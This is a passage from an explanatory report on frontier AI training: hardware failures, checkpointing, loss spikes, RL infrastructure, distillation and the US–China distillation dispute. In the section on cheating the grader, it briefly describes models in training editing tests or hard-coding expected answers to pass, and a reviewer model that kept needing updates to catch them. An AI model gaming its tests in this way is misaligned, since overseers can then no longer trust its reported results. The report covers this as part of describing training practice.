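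Evidence from hiring is mixed on how closely AI follows the laser case. ByteDance improved after recruiting a leader who had worked on Gemini, as Collins would have expected. But DeepSeek and Moonshot built competitive models without hiring from the leading American labs, whereas no laboratory in Collins's study succeeded without contact with one that already had. AI developers can evidently learn more of what they need from papers, released code and public models than laser builders could from articles.

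### Cheap ideas and expensive choices

Many of the ideas in published recipes took little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper. The Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or roughly $70 at the prices in the worked example. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no FLOP, although some of these needed many chips at once for short tests. One of them, ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training across many chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

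Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have made under a strict compute limit. About half needed no more than the total compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, and about half could have been made with eight H100s. A small lab can therefore have enough compute to invent useful methods, and much of the past progress would still have been possible under these limits.

The study leaves out most of the compute used to decide which ideas to adopt. Barnett counted only experiments in the papers that introduced each successful method, which excludes failed attempts, much of the later testing at large scale, RL, and the secret methods of closed labs. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount required grew 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028. A lab may need to try many projects of that size for each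 one that works.

### AI models that choose experiments

Experienced staff are valuable in large part because they can pick good experiments, an ability researchers often call taste. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), an AI model chose experiments more efficiently than recruited experts.

A newcomer that can use such a model may need to run fewer experiments and recruit fewer experts to find out what works. This would most help a lab with plenty of chips but few experienced researchers.

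But an AI model's success in a test may not predict success in choosing changes for a run of 10^26 FLOP, where the deciding evidence can cost millions of dollars. AI models also seem weaker when nobody has defined the problem for them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and that its staff judged none of the results useful. RL works best where a program can check the answer, and the choice of a new research direction is hard to check quickly. A newcomer would still need people who can decide what to work on.

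Work on data may be the best opportunity. Patel and Han cite Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data are the kind automated researchers could find by training models on different mixtures and comparing the results. In their small-scale tests, data had also brought the larger gain. A newcomer with spare chips could run many such comparisons, although differences between mixtures in small models may again not hold in large ones.

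The leading labs can use the same public models as newcomers, and they also have better unreleased ones, such as the three internal models in Anthropic's charts. If the better models choose better experiments, these labs learn more from the same compute than a newcomer. They also have far more compute for running the models and the experiments, and years of private results to give the models as a starting point.

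Some evidence suggests that this advantage has begun to matter. METR found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thinks AI probably drove much of the gain but has no decisive evidence. Public models may therefore help a newcomer make up for missing experts and reach today's level sooner, but the labs with the best unreleased models can use them to move the frontier further away.

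## Running the training: how runs fail and how the failure shows

Once a lab has chosen its recipe, it has to keep thousands of chips working on the same model for weeks. In each step of the run, the chips process one batch of text and then adjust the model's parameters.

Engineers divide this work among the chips in four main ways, and large runs combine several of them. Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch, and the groups combine their adjustments at the end of the step. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer, so the chips that share a layer exchange results every time they compute it. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a block of consecutive layers, and the chip passes its results to the next one. Expert parallelism, used for mixture-of-experts models, puts different experts (blocks of parameters) on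 different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold its experts.

All four methods make chips wait for one another. If one chip in a group fails, the whole group has to recover together, according to AMD's *Resilient Large-Scale Training*. In ordinary training the groups also wait for each other at the end of every step, so a broken chip stops the entire run and a slow one slows all the others to its speed.

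The chip at fault can be hard to find, because all the others seem stuck too. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at Meta that collects data from every chip every 5 to 20 seconds and traces which one the rest are waiting for. The team deliberately caused about 1,500 faults in jobs with hundreds of chips, and the tool identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases.

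### Hardware failures

Meta trained OPT-175B, an early open model, on 992 A100 chips. *OPT* (2022) reports that hardware failures over two months led to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones. The run therefore stopped roughly once every 14 hours. Meta also took more than 100 servers out of the cluster.

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 466 interruptions in 54 days, of which 419 were unexpected, or one every 3.1 hours. About 78% of the unexpected interruptions came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Meta still spent over 90% of the time on useful training.

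The most detailed recent record is the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, an American start-up. Beam is the company's first open-weight model, so the report shows what a relative newcomer went through. The table compares Beam's pretraining with Meta's runs. The 2.6-hour figure assumes eight chips per server.

| Run | Chips | Average time between stops | Productive time |
|---|---|---|---|
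| OPT-175B | 992 A100s | about 14 hours | not given |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 H100s | 3.1 hours | over 90% |
| Beam | 6,144 GB300s | 4.7 hours | 77% |
| Meta, recurring job reported in 2026 | about 32,000 | about 2.6 hours | 95% to 97% |
| Meta, estimate for ordinary training, 2026 | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% |

ByteDance also reached 97% productive time, over three months on 9,600 chips, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Its monitoring system counted 44,184 failures in those months. Most of them evidently did not stop the run, because the remaining 3% of the time would allow an average stop of only about five seconds per failure.

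### What checkpoints save

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model and everything else the run needs to continue. The Llama 3 run could not have finished without checkpoints, because its cluster had a failure every 3.1 hours on average. If failures occurred at random, the chance of getting through a day without one was roughly 1 in 2,300.

After a failure, the lab loses the time it takes to restart plus the work since the last checkpoint, which on average is half the interval between checkpoints:

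share of time lost ≈ (restart time + half the checkpoint interval) ÷ time between failures

If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster ten times as large as the one used to train Llama 3 would stop every 18.6 minutes. The table is based on an assumed restart time of 10 minutes.

| Chips | Time between failures | Checkpoint interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 186 minutes | 60 minutes | 22% |
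| 16,384 | 186 minutes | 10 minutes | 8% |
| 163,840 | 18.6 minutes | 10 minutes | 81% |
| 163,840 | 18.6 minutes | 2 minutes | 59% |

Saving checkpoints often solves most of the problem for the smaller cluster, but in the larger one, restarting alone would take up 54% of the time, however often the lab saved them.

Failures do not always rise in proportion to the number of chips. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a failure occurs every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips, about as often as the calculation predicts for 164,000. In earlier figures, failures rose more slowly than the number of chips. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a 1,024-chip job at Meta. The Llama 3 training run used sixteen times as many chips but stopped only about 2.5 times as often. The quality of the cluster and how well the operator weeds out bad machines can matter as much as the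 number of chips.

Meta's method for very large clusters restarts only the group of chips that contains the fault. The other groups keep training, and once the faulty group is repaired, it copies the current state of the model from them. In a test on about 98,000 chips, this cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3, which would raise productive time from 44% to 80%. Meta found no significant harm to the model, but it tested for harm on only 256 chips and extrapolated.

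### Why a newcomer's first weeks are the worst

A lab with a new cluster does not yet know which machines are unreliable. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training on a cluster that had never been in production, which made faulty chips more likely and required extra pauses for maintenance and tests. New types of chip also bring software problems. According to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), some basic software did not yet work properly on Nvidia's B200 when the developers of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, used it. When they expanded from 16 servers to 60, throughput fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens a second, presumably per chip, and they had to change how they split the model.

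Reflection had similar trouble. Several power failures made its whole fleet unusable. When a network card failed, a bug in Nvidia's communication software made the run hang instead of report an error. In all, the run needed 103 recoveries in about 20 days of training. Per chip, that is 1.75 times Llama 3's failure rate.

The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new training step. But the chips needed another 50 minutes to get back to 95% of their normal speed, so a typical restart took about an hour. In 19 cases the run crashed again before regaining full speed.

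For the last fifth of the steps, Reflection relaunched the run with all its fixes, including better detection of faulty hardware and a different checkpoint schedule. Productive time rose from 73% to 92%. Had it been 92% from the start, pretraining would have taken about 18 days instead of 22. *HLAT* (2024) reports a similar gain from automation in an earlier project. A test run on Amazon's Trainium chips was up 78% of the time when people restarted it by hand, while the main run, with automatic recovery, was up 99%.

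These losses come on top of low utilisation. Beam's chips averaged 18% of their peak speed during training, including the slow periods after restarts. Only 77% of the time was productive, so overall utilisation was about 14%. A newcomer with the same overall utilisation on the H100s in the worked example would pay $500 million for the run instead of $175 million.

The work also takes people. Reflection had two engineers on call at all times, in 24-hour shifts, and they recorded every failure and its fix in a shared logbook for later shifts to consult.

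### Chips that give wrong answers

A faulty chip can also keep running and return wrong numbers without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. It caused six of the interruptions to Llama 3's training, and Google estimated that it happened every week or two during Gemini's training, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

On Meta's cluster of about 32,000 chips, numerical faults of this kind caused 37 of 678 interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven servers, but each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. Meta now looks for faulty servers by running the same training on many servers and checking that the results are identical.

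### Sudden jumps in the loss

Even when the hardware works, the model can stop learning. The most visible symptom is a spike, a sudden jump in the loss. The model may recover by itself, or the loss may keep rising until the run is useless. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) recounts that Google's PaLM had about twenty spikes. Its engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and skipped some batches of data. Meta tried several remedies while training OPT-175B. Limiting the size of each update more strictly helped. Changing to a simpler optimiser soon stopped progress, so the team changed back.

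Moonshot tried to prevent spikes in Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model released in July 2025. It wanted to use Muon, an optimiser that learns more from each token than the usual one but becomes unstable in large models. The instability arose in attention, the part of the model that scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. Each score is the product of a "query" for the current token and a "key" for the earlier one. *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a set of Chinese notes on Moonshot's report, states that the scores quickly passed 1,000 in a medium-sized test.

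Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, checks the highest score after each update. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) explains the rule. If the highest score S is above a threshold τ, the program multiplies the weights that produce the queries and those that produce the keys by

√(τ / S)

Moonshot set the threshold τ to 100. If the highest score is 400, the factor is one half, and halving both the queries and the keys cuts their product to a quarter, which lowers the score to 100. The program does this separately for each attention head, one of many units that calculate such scores in parallel, and doesn't change the stable ones. It rescaled about 12.7% of the heads at least once in the first 70,000 steps, and after that all of them stayed below the threshold.

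*Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any loss spikes. Nobody has published a full-sized run of the same model without QK-Clip, so the evidence that QK-Clip prevented spikes comes mainly from the smaller test. QK-Clip also did not fully solve the problem for larger models. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* describes numbers growing out of control in a different part of Kimi K3, where Moonshot had to add a new limit.

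### Bad data and overloaded experts

Bad training text can also cause loss spikes. A single long file of poor quality can fill a whole batch if the program reads documents in order. Shuffling the text in small pieces fixes this. Reflection made its test runs exactly repeatable so that engineers could look up which batch had caused a jump in the loss. They found corrupted text, broken formatting and heavy repetition, and built filters to remove them.

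Mixture-of-experts models can also fail by sending too many tokens to a few experts. The chips that hold those experts then slow down all the others or run out of memory, while the remaining experts learn little. The symptom is a growing gap between the load on the busiest expert and the average load. DeepSeek-V3 corrects this by making underused experts slightly more likely to receive tokens, in fixed steps. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says this method reacts slowly when the load changes, so Moonshot calculates the correction directly from the distribution of scores.

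Reflection kept DeepSeek's method but gradually reduced the steps to zero, because it suspected that large corrections were harmful late in training. By the end of Beam's pretraining, the busiest expert handled only 4% more than an equal share. In the next stage, which used more science and code, Reflection turned the balancing off because forcing an equal load kept the experts from specialising.

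### SmolLM3 and the bug that the loss did not show

Some faults leave the loss looking normal. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes one that forced the company to restart training SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters. Hugging Face had trained several models before and tested its plans for SmolLM3 on 100 billion tokens. The full run was to cover 11 trillion tokens on 384 H100s.

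Training slowed sharply within hours of launch. The full 24-terabyte dataset was too large for the shared storage, which kept moving parts of it elsewhere. Engineers copied the data onto every server and kept a spare server ready with its own copy. The slowdowns continued because the program that fed data to the chips built an index that grew with the planned length of the run. The short tests had barely shown this problem. The replacement program read text in order, which made the loss noisier, so the team had to shuffle the data again.

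After these repairs, training seemed to go well for two days, with the loss falling and benchmark scores rising. But at about 1 trillion tokens, the scores were lower than those of the company's previous model, SmolLM2, at the same point in its training, even though SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion parameters.

SmolLM3 was too large for one chip, so the team used tensor parallelism to split each layer across two. Both chips started from the same random numbers instead of different ones, which left the two halves of each layer too similar. The tests had the same bug, so comparing them could show which recipe was better, but not that all of them were worse than they should have been.

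Once the team noticed the gap, it found the bug within a day because it had already tested almost everything else that differed from SmolLM2. It restarted the run from scratch, losing about a trillion tokens of training. In the worked example, losing the same fraction of a run would waste about $16 million and nearly three days.

A newcomer may take longer to notice such a bug because it has no earlier model of its own to compare against. Hugging Face suggests asking developers of open models for checkpoints from the middle of their runs.

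### Reinforcement learning

RL needs several systems that pretraining does not. Some chips run the current model to generate attempts, and others train it on the results. If the model has to write code or use tools, each attempt also needs a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model cannot damage anything outside. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that Moonshot used 51 million sandboxes for Kimi K3.

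RL took more compute than pretraining for Beam. Reflection used about 10,500 chips for four weeks of RL, or roughly 7 million chip-hours if the chips ran throughout, compared with 3.2 million for pretraining. About 80% of the chips generated attempts, and the model made more than 100 million attempts in all. A lab that budgets mainly for pretraining could therefore run out of compute halfway through training.

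#### Slow attempts

Some attempts take much longer than others. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the median was 12 minutes, but about 2% took more than an hour. Roughly one in five training steps included at least one attempt that had taken over six hours. If every step had to wait for its slowest attempt, most of the chips would sit idle.

Reflection let training continue in the meantime. The generating chips received the new parameters after every step and carried on with unfinished attempts, so a single attempt could contain text from several versions of the model. On average, the text was five versions old by the time the model learned from it. Generating more attempts in parallel keeps the training chips busy but makes the text older, and Reflection had to keep adjusting the balance as the tasks changed. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes another solution: pausing slow attempts, saving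 their sandboxes and resuming them after the model has changed.

A run can also go wrong when the generating and training programs give slightly different results for the same model. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small rounding difference can send a token to another expert and change the later results. Reflection recorded which experts each token had used during generation and made the training program use the same ones.

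#### Building tasks and graders

The model learns from the difference between better and worse attempts at the same task. If all attempts fail, or all succeed, it learns nothing about how to solve the task. The right difficulty depends on the model, so the lab has to keep replacing tasks as the model improves.

Reflection collected several million tasks from public sources, vendors and its own programs, and kept nearly one million. It found the public tasks useful early on, but they needed heavy filtering. The vendors' tasks were good but expensive. For programming, it took real changes from software projects and asked the model to reproduce them. An automatic test had to fail before the change and pass after it. AI models then checked whether the instructions were clear enough and tried to write wrong solutions that would still pass.

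#### Cheating the grader

Models learn to exploit flaws in the grader, which researchers call reward hacking. A model may edit the tests or write the expected answers directly into its code. The symptom is a training score that rises while scores on separate tests do not.

Reflection had a second AI model review every programming solution that passed its test. If the reviewer found cheating, the attempt counted as a failure. The company had to update the reviewer's instructions during the run because the model being trained kept finding new tricks. It also removed tasks that turned out to be exploitable. The reviewer may still have missed some cheating.

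#### Gains that stay in one area

Training on mathematics may do little for a model's programming. There is some evidence for this from Beam, which Reflection trained for part of the run on only mathematics, science and competitive programming, and then on only software engineering. Beam's software engineering scores held steady during the first of these phases. Its score on a test of web research rose from 50.1 to 57.9 before it had trained on any search tasks, and Reflection presents this as evidence of general ability. But Reflection did no comparison run, so it is hard to say which part of the training helped.

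Combining skills in one model can also go wrong. Reflection trained one model for technical work and another for conversation and safety, then trained a third to imitate both. The combined model recovered most of their abilities and beat the technical model on several programming tests, but on DeepSWE, a hard software engineering test, it scored 40.2% to the technical model's 43.4%. It also sometimes ignored small changes to a request, such as a different output format. Hugging Face saw a similar problem when it taught SmolLM3 to answer both with and without long reasoning. Training examples of one kind had little effect on most scores for the other.

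### How an outsider can recognise a troubled run

Most of these failures never become public, so outsiders have to infer them from what a lab releases and when. One sign is a long delay, such as Meta's repeated postponement of Llama 4 Behemoth. Hardware failures alone usually explain only short delays. The run in the worked example takes 29 days without interruptions, 38 days at Beam's 77% productive time and 66 days at 44%. If a model is many months late, the lab more likely had to restart, disliked the results or received its chips late.

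Gaps in the published benchmarks are another sign. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares Beam with seven other open-weight models but leaves many cells blank where it found no reported score. Beam comes first on two well-known programming tests, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, but the tables have no results on either for the five strongest competitors. On DeepSWE, where all five have results, Beam comes last of the six. The report also describes Beam's reasoning as "frontier-level", yet Beam scored 36.0% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, below all five of those models.

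Because some cells are blank, a reader should look first at the tests on which all the main competitors have a score. The blanks do not mean that Reflection hid anything, since the other developers may never have published those scores, and Reflection did print the results that made Beam look weak.

Detailed engineering records are a good sign. Moonshot published Kimi K2's unsmoothed loss curve for every step, so any spike would have been visible. But the absence of such records is only weak evidence of a problem, because the leading labs do not publish them either.

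## Catching up by copying: published methods, observed results and distillation

A lab can avoid some failed runs and experiments by following another lab that has already succeeded. In April 2026, Epoch AI analysed how far this could take a lab with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. Such a lab can try to invent better methods faster than the leaders, reproduce methods the leaders have found, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. All three let it get more from its compute, but they close the gap only if they help the follower more than the leader. If both labs learn to get three times as much from each chip, the leader is still about ten times ahead.

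### Inventing faster

A shortage of chips gives researchers a strong reason to save compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which compresses what a model stores about earlier tokens. It also developed GRPO, an RL method that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task, so the lab doesn't have to train a second model to estimate the expected score. Risky ideas also take less compute to try in a small run, and Epoch AI suggests that labs with very large runs may prefer recipes they already trust.

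But the leaders can run more experiments, pay more for researchers and check whether a gain holds at large scale. OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. That makes it hard to argue that a shortage of compute makes labs more inventive overall, and Epoch AI thinks the opposite is more likely. It doesn't prove that these inventions needed a lot of compute, though, and Barnett's figures suggest that many did not. The leaders can also use whatever a follower publishes, and DeepSeek published both of its methods.

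### Reproducing other labs' methods

Economists call it a spillover when one company's research benefits another. In AI, this happens, for example, when researchers change jobs or a lab reconstructs a competitor's method from public information.

Google DeepMind showed the results of AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein structures, in late 2020 but did not publish the full method until July 2021. In the intervening period of about seven months, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, from a general outline of the design. Epoch AI estimates from a published chart that RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of how well predicted structures match real ones, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

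Reasoning models also spread within months. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and makes a speculative guess of 4 × 10^25 for o1. A tenfold saving would offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute, but one uncertain comparison is weak evidence that followers can usually save this much. Epoch AI also repeats a rumour that Anthropic, another leading developer, reproduced the idea behind o1 about two weeks after OpenAI announced it.

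A follower also needs time to use what it learns. At the recent pace, the frontier rises by about 3.5 ECI points during a three-month training run. Followers still need to run experiments despite these spillovers, since MiniMax and Z.ai use most of their R&D compute for work other than final runs. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying methods can make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

### How distillation works

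Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger model, the teacher. It usually involves these steps:

1. The developer collects prompts in the areas where it wants the student to improve.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, including any visible reasoning.
3. It removes bad answers, for example by running the code or having another model grade the text.
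4. It trains the student to predict each token of the remaining answers, as in pretraining.
5. It tests the student and collects more prompts where the student is still weak.

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and made 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

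In the original meaning of distillation, the student learns from all the probabilities the teacher gives for the next token:

loss = −Σ p_teacher × ln(p_student)

The sum covers every possible token. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, while the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The loss is 0.89, and it falls to its minimum of 0.80 when the student matches the teacher. A competitor that sees only the teacher's text gets one of the three tokens per sample, so it needs many samples to learn the proportions. The lab that owns the teacher always has the full probabilities, and it can also use teachers it has not released.

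Distillation is cheap compared with a frontier run. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the price of Claude Opus 5.5 as $20 per million output tokens, so 100 billion would cost $2 million. Training on them would cost even less. *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (字母榜, 2026), a Chinese news article, puts the active parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro at about 104 billion. One pass through the data with a model of that size would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule, which would cost roughly $110,000 at the prices in the worked example.

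### What the student keeps

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several sizes of Qwen2.5 using 800,000 examples (about 4 billion tokens). The table shows the results on AIME (competition mathematics), MATH (easier mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
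| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student scored 86% as high as the teacher on MATH but only 36% as high on AIME. The student's GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions. The MATH result alone therefore overstates how much of the teacher's ability distillation transferred.

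The estimated saving also depends on the test. The distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models with the same GPQA score, and orders of magnitude less than ordinary models with the same MATH score. Epoch AI therefore also looked at models that do well on a wider range of tests. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training recipe, so it contributed at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time. Epoch AI concludes that distillation can probably reduce compute several-fold, but not tenfold. The evidence for this is weak, because fewer tokens and fewer parameters are different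 kinds of saving.

Small student models also lose knowledge. OpenAI's mini models often do worse on questions that require recalling many facts, and some distilled models do well mainly on the benchmarks their developers had in mind.

Distillation cannot replace the follower's own RL either. A model usually has to learn from its own mistakes to act reliably in many environments, and a teacher's finished answers do not show those mistakes. The follower still has to build the tasks, graders and sandboxes and pay for the attempts. Even so, Epoch AI thinks distillation is the way of catching up most likely to help followers more than leaders.

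### How fast an old capability becomes cheap

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model falls. The author combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025 with the models' scores on Artificial Analysis's main index. For each score, the author selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to estimate how fast that minimum fell. The weighted average across scores is a fall of about 60-fold a year, and the median is 16-fold. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

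If compute requirements fall by a factor of g each year, a follower that matches a model t years later needs 1/g^t as much compute. The table applies this to the $175 million run in the worked example.

| Fall per year | Cost after 4 months | Cost after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $139 million | $88 million |
| 16-fold | $69 million | $11 million |
| 60-fold | $45 million | $2.9 million |
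| 200-fold | $30 million | $0.9 million |

A follower four months behind saves 2.5-fold to 3.9-fold on its final training run under the two main estimates, in line with Epoch AI's view that distillation saves several-fold. The savings from following later and from distillation should not be multiplied together, because some later models may have achieved their savings by learning from earlier ones.

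One critic objected that the estimate depends on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Meta and xAI are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the critic argued that any efficient model that later matched theirs would make progress look too fast. When the author reran the analysis without these two models, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic then withdrew the claim that they drove the result.

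The yearly rates for individual scores also vary widely, from about twofold to 30,000-fold. The data leave out many closed models whose compute is unknown. If o1 used less compute than Grok 3, for example, the starting point was lower and the fall less steep. Newer models may have trained on material that resembles the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some of the computation from training to use. The critic still agreed that the compute needed to catch up falls much faster than the older estimate of threefold a year. All these figures cover only the final training run, not the experiments that led to it.

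### What DeepSeek and Moonshot spent

DeepSeek and Moonshot are the strongest evidence that a lab can follow the leaders cheaply. DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of training DeepSeek-V3, the model on which it built R1, at $5.6 million. This is plausible, since the run's 4 × 10^24 FLOP would cost $7 million at the prices used earlier. But the figure excludes staff and earlier research and experiments. If DeepSeek's total R&D compute was 4.4 to 10 times that of its final run, as at the three companies Epoch AI studied, that compute cost roughly $25 million to $56 million.

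In the September 2026 advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI call the $5.6 million figure misleading for another reason, because it excludes the true cost of data taken from American models. That cost probably adds no more than a few million dollars if it means the price of the queries, but it could add far more if it means a share of what it cost to develop the American models.

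Moonshot's costs are less clear. Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters, so pretraining it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and cost about $5 million. Kimi K3 is much larger. If Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion to 31 trillion tokens, pretraining cost $17 million to $34 million. RL adds to that and probably accounts for a growing share of the total. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot used substantially more RL compute for K3.1 Pro than for K3 and trained it on hundreds of types of task at once. 字母榜 reports that K3.1 Pro scored 312 points higher than K3 on GDPval-AA, a ranking based on realistic work tasks. On the usual scale for such rankings, this means graders would prefer K3.1 Pro's work about 86% of the time.

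Both companies are therefore cheap by the leaders' standards, but neither gets by on distillation and a small final run alone.

### How far behind the followers have been

Raschka gives the lag of several open-weight models on the day their weights came out.

| Model | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
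| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |

These figures can underestimate the lag. When the frontier jumps, the first closed model to match or beat an open model's score may be well ahead of it. Llama 3.1 405B came out 71 days after GPT-4o but scored 86 to GPT-4o's 95.5 on a composite of four benchmarks by SemiAnalysis. DeepSeek-V3 came close, with 94.1, in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o.

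Other measures also show open models behind, but differ on whether they are catching up. Epoch AI once put the average gap at three months and about 7 ECI points, but its later analysis puts it at four months and 8 points since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Nathan Lambert gives a much longer lag of 6 to 18 months, but stresses that it has stayed stable even though the open labs have far smaller budgets.

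In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro seemed to have almost closed the gap. According to Willison, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both at 53. By early December it was twelfth with 47 points, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to the Chinese commentary *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁瑞峰, 2026). It fell partly because of new leading models and partly because the index changed in late October, adding harder engineering and research tasks and more private questions. The new version may have exposed weaknesses that the old one missed.

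DeepSeek no longer leads the open models. Franzen reports that its V4.1-Flash ranked below Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. In *Prediction*, Dborin used a chart of open models' shrinking lag to forecast that one would be at the frontier on 3 December 2026. The best open model was 93 days behind on that day, according to Raschka's figures.

### The dispute over distillation

In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly sent requests through "transfer stations", which are resellers that hide where a request comes from, and through shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. They switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. The agencies say distillation is the core of these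 companies' AI development.

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson calling distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Reuters reported that in private talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but had made no firm commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competing ones.

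Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have also built products on Chinese open models. But the owners of those models released them for others to build on, so using them is different from evading another company's restrictions.

The advisory says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Grok 4, among other models, to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Grok 4 came out in the summer of 2025, months after the original R1 and V3, so DeepSeek could have used their outputs only for later versions.

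The agencies also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. A Moonshot employee mocked this, writing that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Raschka's figures imply that Fable 5 was available by about 9 June, which would leave five weeks rather than two. Both intervals are too short to develop the whole model but long enough for a late training stage. With 10,000 H100s, one pass through 100 billion tokens would take less than a day, even at 10% utilisation. So the timing doesn't rule out the accusation, but Moonshot must have done most of the work of building K3 without data from Fable 5.

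Nobody has published a measurement of how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Token counts cannot settle the question, because even 100 billion tokens would be less than 1% of Kimi K2's pretraining text, but a few billion well-chosen tokens can change a model a lot in the later stages of training, as the R1 experiment showed.

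tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part and a part that comes from the United States, which also includes smuggled chips and purchased RL environments. They single out distillation because its influence is plausibly large and American companies could do something about it. A test would be to cut off access and see whether the lag grows. The advisory recommends steps in that direction, such as detecting suspicious accounts and subtly changing the answers they receive to make the data less useful.

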